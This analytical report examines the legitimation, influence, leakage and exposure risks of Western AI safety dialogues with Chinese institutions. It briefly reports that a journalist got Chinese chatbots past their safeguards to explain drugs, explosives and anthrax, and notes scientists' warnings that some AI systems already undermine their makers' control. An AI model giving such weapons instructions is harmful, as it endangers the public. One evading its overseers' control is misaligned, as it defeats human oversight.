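# Legitimation and influence risks of Western engagement with Chinese AI institutions

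## The exchanges, the institutions and the four dangers

Western researchers, foundations and officials meet Chinese counterparts several times a year to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, including cyberattacks, AI-assisted biological weapons and systems that escape human control. Supporters of these meetings point out that American and Chinese companies make the world's most powerful AI models. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who argues that unless leaders in both countries can see some of each other's safety work, they will assume the other side is giving up safety for speed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing worries that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, according to a summary in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts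 are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter issue from the research group Concordia AI.

Critics answer that the meetings can legitimize the Chinese government's goals, give the Chinese Communist Party a channel of influence, or pass sensitive knowledge to a rival. Chinese participants also face a risk, because contact with foreigners can bring them under suspicion at home.

### Three tracks

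Diplomats classify such meetings by who attends. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks mix experts with officials attending in a private capacity, and Track 2 talks include no officials. Thorbecke counts a dozen Track 1.5 and Track 2 discussions of AI between Chinese and Western groups since 2023.

American and Chinese officials held Track 1 talks in Geneva in May 2024. The best-known Track 2 series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began near Oxford in October 2023, with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the participants, and later met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants usually sign a public statement at the end of each meeting. In Shanghai in 2025, they agreed that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' control, according to 80,000 Hours' career review *China-related AI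 safety and governance*.

Track 1.5 is harder to illustrate. The security conference now called the Beijing Xiangshan Forum fits the definition only loosely, because defence ministers also attend in their official role. Chinese military bodies organise the conference, which began in 2006, and they raised it to Track 1.5 level in 2014. Speakers there have discussed AI in warfare.

The labels are even less clear on the Chinese side. 80,000 Hours notes that Chinese university departments and think tanks working on AI governance are typically state-backed and may deal directly with particular government departments. A professor from one of them counts as a non-official in Track 2 but may also brief a ministry. What participants discuss can also reach state media. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, drew on both a core participant in US-China Track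 2 talks and people close to the Chinese negotiators for its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss").

### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

The Geneva dialogue was the first meeting devoted to AI between the two governments. Later in 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, an agreement that Concordia AI's newsletter traces to the Geneva dialogue. Then formal discussion of AI risk stopped for two years.

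The US and China agreed to restart government talks on AI when President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed the two leaders' agreement on 19 May, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but gave no agenda. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

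On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. Lim and Kok (2026) collected analysts' reactions in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thought the system could become the first US-China mechanism built for an AI crisis, and one that did not require the two sides to trust each other first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that it was easily achievable but doubted that the two governments would use it well. The precedents are poor. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts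 by phone.

China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the "first dialogue" on AI, meaning the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Holding the dialogue under that mechanism went against Thorbecke's argument, made ten days earlier, that AI safety talks must stay insulated from the trade contest so that nobody could barter safety promises for tariffs or chips.

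Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced an agreement on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to the White House fact sheet, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese state news agency Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026). Both governments' accounts pointed to another meeting in or by November. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to trigger the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the new working groups.

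Yuyuan Tantian listed what the Chinese side might want from the November round: a shared definition of "major risk", rules on which incidents each side must report and how fast, some consequence for failing to report, and a say for more countries. Bessent's preview, in a speech on 10 November, included an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

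Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military action that uses AI. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that they agreed on less about civilian rules. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as due that month. In the magazine's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), the commentator Gilad Abiri was already proposing that later talks cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

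### The main Chinese participants

Five organisations recur in the exchanges outside government. Their closeness to the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, varies.

- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Its members launched it in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries.
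- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance does research on both subjects in its name, under Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a large state-backed laboratory that builds models and publishes safety research on frontier systems.
- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, under the policy scholar Xue Lan, works on international rules. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, quoted above, speak for a different Tsinghua body, the Center for International Security and Strategy.
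- Concordia AI, based in Beijing, connects Chinese and foreign researchers and publishes a yearly report on AI safety in China. Its findings do not always flatter: only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

### Four dangers

*Legitimation* occurs when an exchange makes a government, its institutions or its policies look more acceptable or authoritative to some audience. Most of the people it could harm take no part in the exchange. They include Chinese citizens who live under the policies and foreign governments that have to bargain with a counterpart whose standing has risen. For example, Beijing is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a foreign scientist who speaks at a Chinese event can look like a supporter without mentioning it. To demonstrate the harm, a researcher would need to show that an exchange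 changed an audience's views, perhaps by telling only some survey respondents about a meeting and comparing their answers with the rest. State television footage of a visiting delegation is weaker evidence because it shows only that someone hoped for the effect.

Some Chinese commentators have the reverse fear, that talks can make American rules look authoritative. In an essay that Concordia AI's newsletter summarised, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into review frameworks that the United States defines alone.

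*Influence work* is an organised effort by a state or party, open or covert, to shape what foreigners believe, say or decide. The Chinese Communist Party has long practised a form of it called united front work, which means winning over or neutralising people and groups outside the Party, at home and abroad. The possible victims are the foreign participants, who may carry home a planted view, and the institutions and voters who rely on their advice. Good evidence has to show both that someone organised the effort (through an instruction, a payment or a planning document, for example) and that it affected what the foreigner later said or did. A change of mind proves little by itself, because the visitor may have heard a good argument. Cai's essay also warns against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.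 Chinese companies would gain if Washington agreed, but many Americans oppose such restrictions for their own reasons, so a researcher's opposition to them after a trip to Shanghai is weak evidence of influence.

*Leakage* is the transfer of sensitive technical, commercial or policy knowledge through an exchange, whether intended or not. A company can lose a trade secret this way, or a government can give away its negotiating position. If the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both protective or civilian uses and harmful or military ones, it may eventually harm people with no connection to either side. A convincing case that leakage occurred would identify the knowledge, give some reason to think that the recipient lacked it before, and trace it to the exchange.

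People easily forget to check whether technology was transferred through a dialogue or by some other route. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Beijing called the charge groundless. Even if the charge is true, a firm can distil a model over the internet without meeting anybody, so the accusation is not evidence about dialogues. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods is a more relevant case, because a good test of whether a model can help with an attack may contain a fair description of the attack.

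*Exposure* is the danger that Chinese participants will be suspected or punished for contact with foreigners. Their colleagues and institutes sometimes face it too. The evidence could be a law, a travel control, or a documented case of detention or a lost post. Surveys help, but frightened people decline to answer them. Official wariness can take milder forms. 80,000 Hours says that more than six months of study abroad may disqualify an applicant from certain Chinese public-sector jobs, such as police posts. Contact can also harm Westerners' careers, though this is less serious than a visit from the security services. Helen Toner of Georgetown University has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make a US security clearance harder to get.

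Any of the four dangers can occur without the others. Public accounts of the official talks of September 2026 concern procedure (a dialogue, a channel, a date) and mention no technical material that changed hands. Yet on 28 September, when asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for global AI governance, Guo Jiakun used his answer to present China as a "solution contributor" that supports the United Nations and a fair system for all. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he also called the exchanges with Washington integral to the relationship China wants. If an official in a third country heard this and became readier to accept Chinese leadership on AI rules, the talks would have conferred legitimacy without leaking anything. Guo's remarks show that the talks were useful to a spokesperson, but do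 not establish that any such official exists.

The reverse is just as easy to imagine. An engineer carelessly reveals a trade secret to another over dinner at a conference, and nobody's standing rises because nobody else hears of it.

### The 80,000 Hours warning

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers meant to do good, has published some of the most detailed guidance for people considering this field. It recommends work on coordination between China and the West for people with the right skills, but says the recommendation is based on a shallow investigation. It also warns readers that they could do harm.

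80,000 Hours estimated that only around 100 people worked full-time on the problem as of 2021, and it warns that people can do more accidental damage when a problem is large and neglected. The easiest way to do such damage is to act alone and mistakenly take a step that the rest of the field would have avoided, which harms everyone. It therefore advises readers to build a good network, consult it, and avoid unilateral action even when they feel sure. It also warns that others may misuse a person's work, so someone who helps bring about a sensible compromise should ask what harmful uses of AI the compromise might permit. A job at a Chinese AI company could advance safety, or it could just speed up the technology and worsen the race.

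The remaining warnings concern politics and careers. Britain has required security vetting for Chinese postgraduates in AI since September 2020. In March 2021 China imposed sanctions on European scholars and institutions, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country.

This list of arguments against the career only partly covers the four dangers. The remark about misuse by "other interested actors" comes close to influence work, but the list does not discuss organised state efforts to cultivate the reader. 80,000 Hours treats dual-use as a property of the technology and leaves out what a participant might give away in conversation. It asks readers to consider the risk to their own reputation, but not how a ministry or state laboratory that hosts them might benefit from that reputation. The drawbacks it describes for Chinese nationals are closed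 jobs and foreign vetting, and it does not mention punishment at home for talking to foreigners. It also asks readers to judge whether the same harm, or worse, would happen without them, and admits that they may get the answer wrong. That question is especially awkward for legitimation, because a host who loses one foreign guest can usually invite another.

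## What party and state documents show about the Chinese institutions

The Chinese Communist Party publishes the rules for its united front work. The Politburo, the Party's leadership body, revised them in November 2020 to replace a trial version from 2015, as Xinhua reported in *CPC publishes revised regulations on united front work* (2021). Chinese AI scientists work in universities like Southeast University in Nanjing, which put the full text of the regulations at the front of a reading pack for its Party study groups a month after the announcement.

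### United front work

Article 2 defines the united front as an alliance under the Party's leadership and describes it as a "magic weapon" for, among other things, consolidating the Party's hold on power. The phrase is Mao's. In *China's United Front Work* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission traces the idea of a united front to Lenin, who recommended temporary alliances with friends and lesser enemies to defeat greater ones. The Commission, which advises the US Congress and is generally hawkish on China, counts coercion as well as co-optation as part of the modern practice.

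Article 5 lists twelve groups to work on, including intellectuals outside the Party, ethnic minorities, religious figures, private businesspeople, Chinese students who are abroad or have returned, and people in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The list does not name foreigners, but its last entry, for anyone else the Party needs to contact and unite with, could include almost anybody. Article 37, on work overseas, mostly concerns the loyalty of Chinese citizens who live or study abroad, but its tasks also include promoting cultural exchange and acting as a bridge to foreign countries to create a favourable international environment.

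Readers disagree about how much can be inferred from those clauses. The Global Taiwan Institute, a think tank in Washington, stated its view in the title *CCP Updates United Front Regulations Expanding Foreign Influence Mission* (2021). Chinese official sources partly support that view. According to China Daily's *Party's hard work bears fruit*, the main function of united front work is to manage relations with influential people and organisations outside the Party, including academic ones, "both within and outside China". In a 2024 article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, Xi Jinping lists winning hearts overseas among the achievements of recent years, but he immediately goes on to mention overseas Chinese and patriotic forces in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Judging by the text alone, a Chinese doctoral student in California is a much clearer target of united front work than her American supervisor.

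The United Front Work Department, an organ of the Central Committee with branches in local Party committees, coordinates united front work. Its duties under Article 9 include finding and cultivating prominent people outside the Party, arranging political posts for them and leading united front work overseas. Many other bodies take part, including, according to the Commission, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body of business, academic and religious leaders; the International Liaison Department, which deals with more than 600 foreign political parties; and the Western Returned Scholars Association, which encourages people educated abroad to contribute their knowledge to China's modernisation.

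The rules on universities matter most for AI exchanges. Universities and research institutes with a heavy load of united front work must set up an office for it, and the rest must make an existing office responsible. Article 17 requires these institutions to give ideological guidance to non-Party academics with senior titles, leaders of research fields and people in middle management or above, and to bring them into united front activities. Article 48 also requires Party bodies to track the political conduct and thinking of prominent non-Party figures, especially their stance on major questions of principle. Famous Chinese AI scientists who are not Party members are therefore targets of united front work, but the regulations do not establish whether they also do this work when they meet foreigners. Because every university has these duties, a critic learns almost nothing about a particular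 Chinese host by discovering that it has a united front office.

United front work aims to build relationships, and much of it is open and legal, unlike espionage, which seeks secrets and depends on concealment. But the two can share people. Alex Joske, a researcher who testified to the Commission, said that Chinese intelligence services had recruited united front figures abroad and that intelligence officers had posed as united front officials. The Commission adds that the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage agency, maintains a think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, that meets foreign scholars. The one case the Commission describes at length is weaker evidence of this overlap. In 2023 US prosecutors accused Liang Litang, a Massachusetts man, of passing information about dissidents to Chinese police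 and united front officials, but a Boston jury acquitted him in February 2025.

United front work differs from diplomacy mainly in who appears to be speaking. An ambassador openly speaks for a government, while united front work often goes through people who seem to speak for themselves, such as a professor or the head of a hometown association, whose ordinary members may know nothing about it. The Commission treats this disguise as one of the harms and excludes ordinary soft power from its definition. But it also calls united front work "inherent in many of the Party-state's global activities", a description so broad that it could cover most AI meetings without helping to identify the worrying ones.

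### The duty to help the intelligence services

Chinese organisations also have legal duties to the security services. The National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and organisations to give state security, police and military bodies the support they need, and the counter-espionage law imposes a similar duty. Foreign critics more often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Its Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for such help.

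In their campaign against the telecoms company Huawei, American officials relied on a broad reading of these articles, under which any Chinese company or university is a potential arm of the intelligence services. Article 10 allows intelligence work abroad as well as at home, and the law makes no exception for organisations with foreign partners.

Those who read the law more narrowly stress the words "in accordance with the law". They can also point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. The law punishes people who obstruct intelligence work, with up to fifteen days' detention in minor cases, but sets no separate penalty for declining to help. In 2018, Huawei's lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun made a similar argument to the US telecoms regulator, saying that Chinese law gave the government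 no power to make a company plant backdoors in its equipment.

Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that this missed the point, because Chinese law does little to restrain the government when it wants something from a company. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center wrote in 2024 that foreigners read too much into Article 7 and that the statute matters less than they think, because the authorities have other ways to get cooperation. If so, repealing the article would change little. American agencies can also order companies to hand over data, and sometimes to keep the order secret, but an American company can challenge the order before an independent judge.

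Suppose an MSS officer asks a Chinese scientist what a British colleague told her about testing models for biological risks. She must answer under the broad reading, while the narrow reading requires her to answer only if the request is lawful intelligence work, which in practice the officer decides. In either case, her colleague should assume that the Chinese state can obtain what he tells her by asking. This does not mean that anyone will ask, or that she came to the meeting to collect information.

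### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best-documented Chinese body in this field because of a study for the Carnegie Endowment, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The study drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents.

CnAISDA arose partly because China had no counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. A year later, ten members launched an international network of such institutes without China. Stanford's DigiChina project, in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), judged that China was absent at least partly because it had no institute. By the time the network launched, several Chinese groups were competing to become the national institute. New institutes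 opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to represent a national one. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that set economic and social policy for five years, called for an AI safety supervision system. CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

Its founders avoided choosing a winner. DigiChina found eight member bodies on the website:

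- Tsinghua University, which also supplies the address and phone number
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the US government put on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in March 2025
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank
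- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which sits under the industry ministry

The last of these puzzled Singer and colleagues. It has little record in AI, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and has an arm that serves the military industry. They guessed it might be there to provide administrative support, or to argue for development against the safety specialists. Zeng Yi's Beijing institute is not a member, but Zeng appears among CnAISDA's leaders through the Academy of Sciences.

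Several of these leaders have held government roles. Fu Ying, the main public spokesperson, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the science ministry's advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. His authority is mainly scientific, but Xi has praised his work in a public letter.

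CnAISDA does not appear to be a government office, though Fu has said it has government support. The Carnegie team later reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed that support. The team still could not tell exactly how CnAISDA relates to the government.

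According to its website, CnAISDA exists for "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign institutes, and in 2025 the site was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA also did not test models, a central task of the British and American institutes, though some of its members do. It has no evident power to make a company submit a model.

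A foreign institute that meets CnAISDA therefore reaches people who can pass a message to senior officials but cannot promise much about how Chinese companies will behave. At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025, companies renewed, under CnAISDA's name, the voluntary safety commitments that 17 of them had signed in December 2024. DeepSeek, probably the best known abroad of the original signatories, did not renew. CnAISDA also has an interest in the meeting itself, because its job is to represent China abroad and meeting foreign institutes is part of that job.

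### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is a different kind of organisation from CnAISDA's members. It describes itself as an independent social enterprise and has to raise its own money. China has no separate national legal form for social enterprises, so the label is weak evidence of who owns and funds the organisation. Its registration record and accounts would be better evidence.

Concordia AI's official ties come through joint work with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The two published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced AI, timed for the 2025 WAIC, and an analysis of Chinese and foreign models based on that framework. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's institute. Concordia AI also has foreign ties. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned.

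The duties described above also apply to private institutions. The intelligence law binds Concordia AI as it binds Tsinghua. The united front regulations have a separate chapter on "new social strata", which include managers and technical staff of private firms and employees of social organisations. Party bodies in their company, neighbourhood or business park must take charge of united front work with them. Under a 2020 Party document, *Opinions on Strengthening the United Front Work of the Private Economy*, united front departments are also to "guide" private companies in improving their corporate governance. The practical difference is probably that the state can intervene less directly in private institutions. It can replace the head of a state laboratory, but it has to influence a small private body through permissions, access and pressure.

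### What Beijing says it wants

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which the foreign ministry published on 26 July 2025, is the fullest official statement of China's aims. Safety is the tenth of its thirteen points. The points before it deal mostly with growth: digital infrastructure, AI in industry, open-source software, data, energy and the removal of "technology barriers". The plan also calls for making global rules mainly through the United Nations, respecting national sovereignty and giving developing countries more help.

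The safety point covers risk assessment, testing, data security, sharing of information about threats and emergency response. These are sensible proposals, and several overlap with what Western governments want. But the plan does not contain the words "catastrophic" or "existential", both of which appeared in CnAISDA's founding document five months earlier. A second action plan, in July 2026, had a similar emphasis. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists data, computing power, open-source development, applications and training among the plan's eight areas.

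The most concrete result so far is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the 2025 WAIC. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) that representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters, and that the UN Secretary-General attended. Eight more countries soon joined. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all the members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). They include Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, but also Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya. Kenya is also a founding member of the network of safety institutes that left China out, so countries evidently can belong to both. Neither the United States nor any EU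 member state is on the list.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members, the business news site Yicai reported. He spoke of getting the organisation running as a task still ahead. SESEC's list of the organisation's priorities includes building skills and capacity in developing countries, matching AI supply with demand, and supporting the UN, but not testing dangerous models.

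In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She says she will not believe it has real traction until a broader range of countries joins. SESEC leaves open whether members will have a genuine say or simply adopt Chinese standards.

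Xi himself gave the keynote at the 2026 WAIC. In the *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he said that AI must always remain under human control, and in the next sentence he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese officials regularly make about American technology restrictions. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. Beijing treats safety as part of a larger programme that also includes market access, development aid and a bigger Chinese role in setting the rules.

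### Two meanings of safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. DigiChina notes that it appears in the Chinese terms for "national security", "cybersecurity" and "AI safety". A foreign scientist and a Chinese official can therefore sign the same sentence about AI *anquan* even if the scientist is thinking of systems that escape human control and the official of threats to the state.

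Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, has shown how much the second meaning matters in practice. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released standards for generative AI that took effect that November. They list 31 main risks, starting with breaches of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity and social stability. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, produced partly by a body central to drafting the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments contributed to the standards.

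Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave only stock praise of government policy, while Alibaba's recommended some programmes alongside similar praise. One question to three models is a small test, but the standards would support his argument without it.

In a second China Media Project article, from late 2025, Colville describes getting DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models to explain how to make drugs, explosives and anthrax. He used an old trick that OpenAI had long since blocked. He asks why a government so devoted to regulating AI had left such a basic gap. Part of his answer is that Beijing regards AI first as a means of raising China's international standing. His best evidence is an official commentary claiming that a Chinese AI safety framework would "gain international trust in safety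 and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. He accepts that some Chinese scientists seem sincere, but doubts that they can push against the state's priorities.

### Whether the concern is real

The case for sincerity is strongest for the scientists. Singer and colleagues trace worries about catastrophic risk among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s, well before there were summits to attend or institutes to represent. Yao told the 2024 WAIC in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", a stronger warning than he would have needed to give just to get conference invitations. Chinese researchers have also built tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which suggests that their concerns extend beyond censorship.

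Evidence of the leadership's views comes mostly from speeches. The official account of a Politburo study session in April 2025 warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. In his 2026 keynote, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, identified this as his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. She was not sure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a subtle but meaningful shift. She argued that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing needs to address foreign concerns if it wants to lead, but she left open whether it would act.

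Like Colville, Singer and the Carnegie team think that Beijing puts growth before safety and backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. They differ from him in expecting the scientists to have some effect within China. Their best example is the industry commitments of December 2024, which closely follow promises that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul. But as of 2025 none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul promises had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

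A measure that required Beijing to give something up would be better evidence than another speech. For example, Beijing could require tests for dangerous capabilities before a company releases an open-source model, and block any model that fails. Even then, the motive might be unclear. Arcesati notes media reports of possible limits on foreign access to Chinese open-source models, and she cannot tell whether the motive is safety or fear of losing technology to rivals.

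### From written duties to actual meetings

The regulations show that Tsinghua must do united front work, and the action plan shows that Beijing wants a larger say in AI rules, but neither records what anyone said at the Oxford or Venice dialogues. A participant's testimony, or a report he filed afterwards, would be much stronger evidence that a particular dialogue was influence work.

Chinese institutions also carry out written rules unevenly. Colville himself recalls that provincial governments constantly broke environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. A university's united front office may similarly do only the minimum. It would be inconsistent to assume that China's AI safety rules are ignored in practice but that every university fully carries out the united front regulations, or to assume the reverse.

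Article 7 of China's intelligence law requires people who help the intelligence services to keep that help secret. If a Chinese scientist has never mentioned being asked for help, that therefore does not show that no one asked.

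## Legitimation: the argument and the experiments that bear on it

A Chinese host can gain legitimacy from a foreign scientist's visit without seeking secrets or trying to influence the scientist's views. A photograph of the scientist at a meeting in Shanghai may be enough, so even a scientist who behaves impeccably there can do the harm that concerns critics.

The critics' argument has four premises:

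1. Respected foreigners attend an event in China, or sign a document with Chinese institutions.
2. The party-state publicises their presence.
3. Some audience takes their presence as approval of the government, one of its institutions or one of its policies.
4. The government gains something that it would otherwise lack.

Attendance lists and newspapers can establish the first two. The third needs evidence about what people believe, and the fourth needs a comparison with what would have happened if the foreigners had not attended.

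What the audience comes to approve of also matters. A Nobel laureate's visit might improve people's opinion of Shanghai as a conference venue, of CnAISDA as China's representative, of WAICO as an international organisation, or of one-party rule itself. Hardly anyone would object if people thought better of Shanghai as a venue, but it would take a lot of evidence to show that a visit improved their opinion of one-party rule.

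The approval may sometimes be correct. Suppose a British official decides that Andrew Yao is worth talking to about loss of control because Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, talks to him. The official is right about that, but he would be wrong to think better of China's chatbot censorship as well, since Yao's scientific work is no reason to.

### The Shanghai statement of July 2025

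The fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety is a good test case because both the scientists and the Chinese authorities published accounts of the week it took place. It ran in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and ended the day before WAIC opened there. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, hosted it with Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, both members of CnAISDA.

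IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists 32 signatories of the closing statement. The foreign signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Sam Bowman of the American AI company Anthropic. The Chinese signatories included Yao, Xue Lan, the former vice-minister Fu Ying, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended but is not on the list, although two of his researchers are.

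The signatories warned that some AI systems already undermine their makers' control, and they asked for three things. Governments should require developers to test advanced models rigorously and to monitor them before and after release. Countries should agree on "global verifiable red lines", meaning things an AI system must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design. The scientists then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, whose responses the organisers do not record. After the 2024 dialogue in Beijing, the organisers had reported that officials "expressed enthusiasm", but that was the organisers' own description.

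Official publicity began before the dialogue was over. On 24 July Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, received Hinton, Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Hinton and the others "praised the city's progress" in innovation, industry and the governance of AI. The city quoted none of them directly, so it is unclear who praised what, or whether the praise went beyond politeness. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about that year's WAIC, reports that the guests added that progress "must be balanced with safety", which the city's English version omits. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with the officials he met, but the official accounts do not specify which dangers they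 discussed.

The national press focused mainly on how many famous people had come. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (Wang, 2025) described a "stellar cast" that included 12 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize and similar honours. Xinhua's *Bridging global intelligence divide* (2025) mentioned Hinton and Schmidt near the top, then covered China's governance plan, a Chinese company's factory in Morocco and an AI weather-warning system donated to Djibouti and Mongolia. After the conference closed, China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) reported that experts from China and abroad had "reached a consensus" to advance coordination.

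None of these three articles mentions the scientists' statement, which really was a consensus of experts from China and abroad. Three English-language articles are a small sample of the Chinese coverage, but the omission is interesting because Wang and Xinhua did report Hinton's warnings. Both included his comparison of AI to a tiger cub that becomes dangerous as it grows up. Wang also quoted his argument that the techniques for making an AI benevolent may be fairly separate from those for making it smarter, so countries could share the former. But the articles left out the demands that would have placed obligations on Chinese developers.

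Other Chinese publications claimed approval that the foreigners had not given in public. In August, Shanghai's information office republished *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025), a China Daily opinion piece by Harvey Dzodin of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. Dzodin contrasts Beijing's governance plan with Washington's AI Action Plan, which he calls irresponsible. He says Hinton obviously favours the Chinese plan and sees the American one as a danger to humanity. He cites no remark by Hinton about either plan, only his general warnings and call for cooperation.

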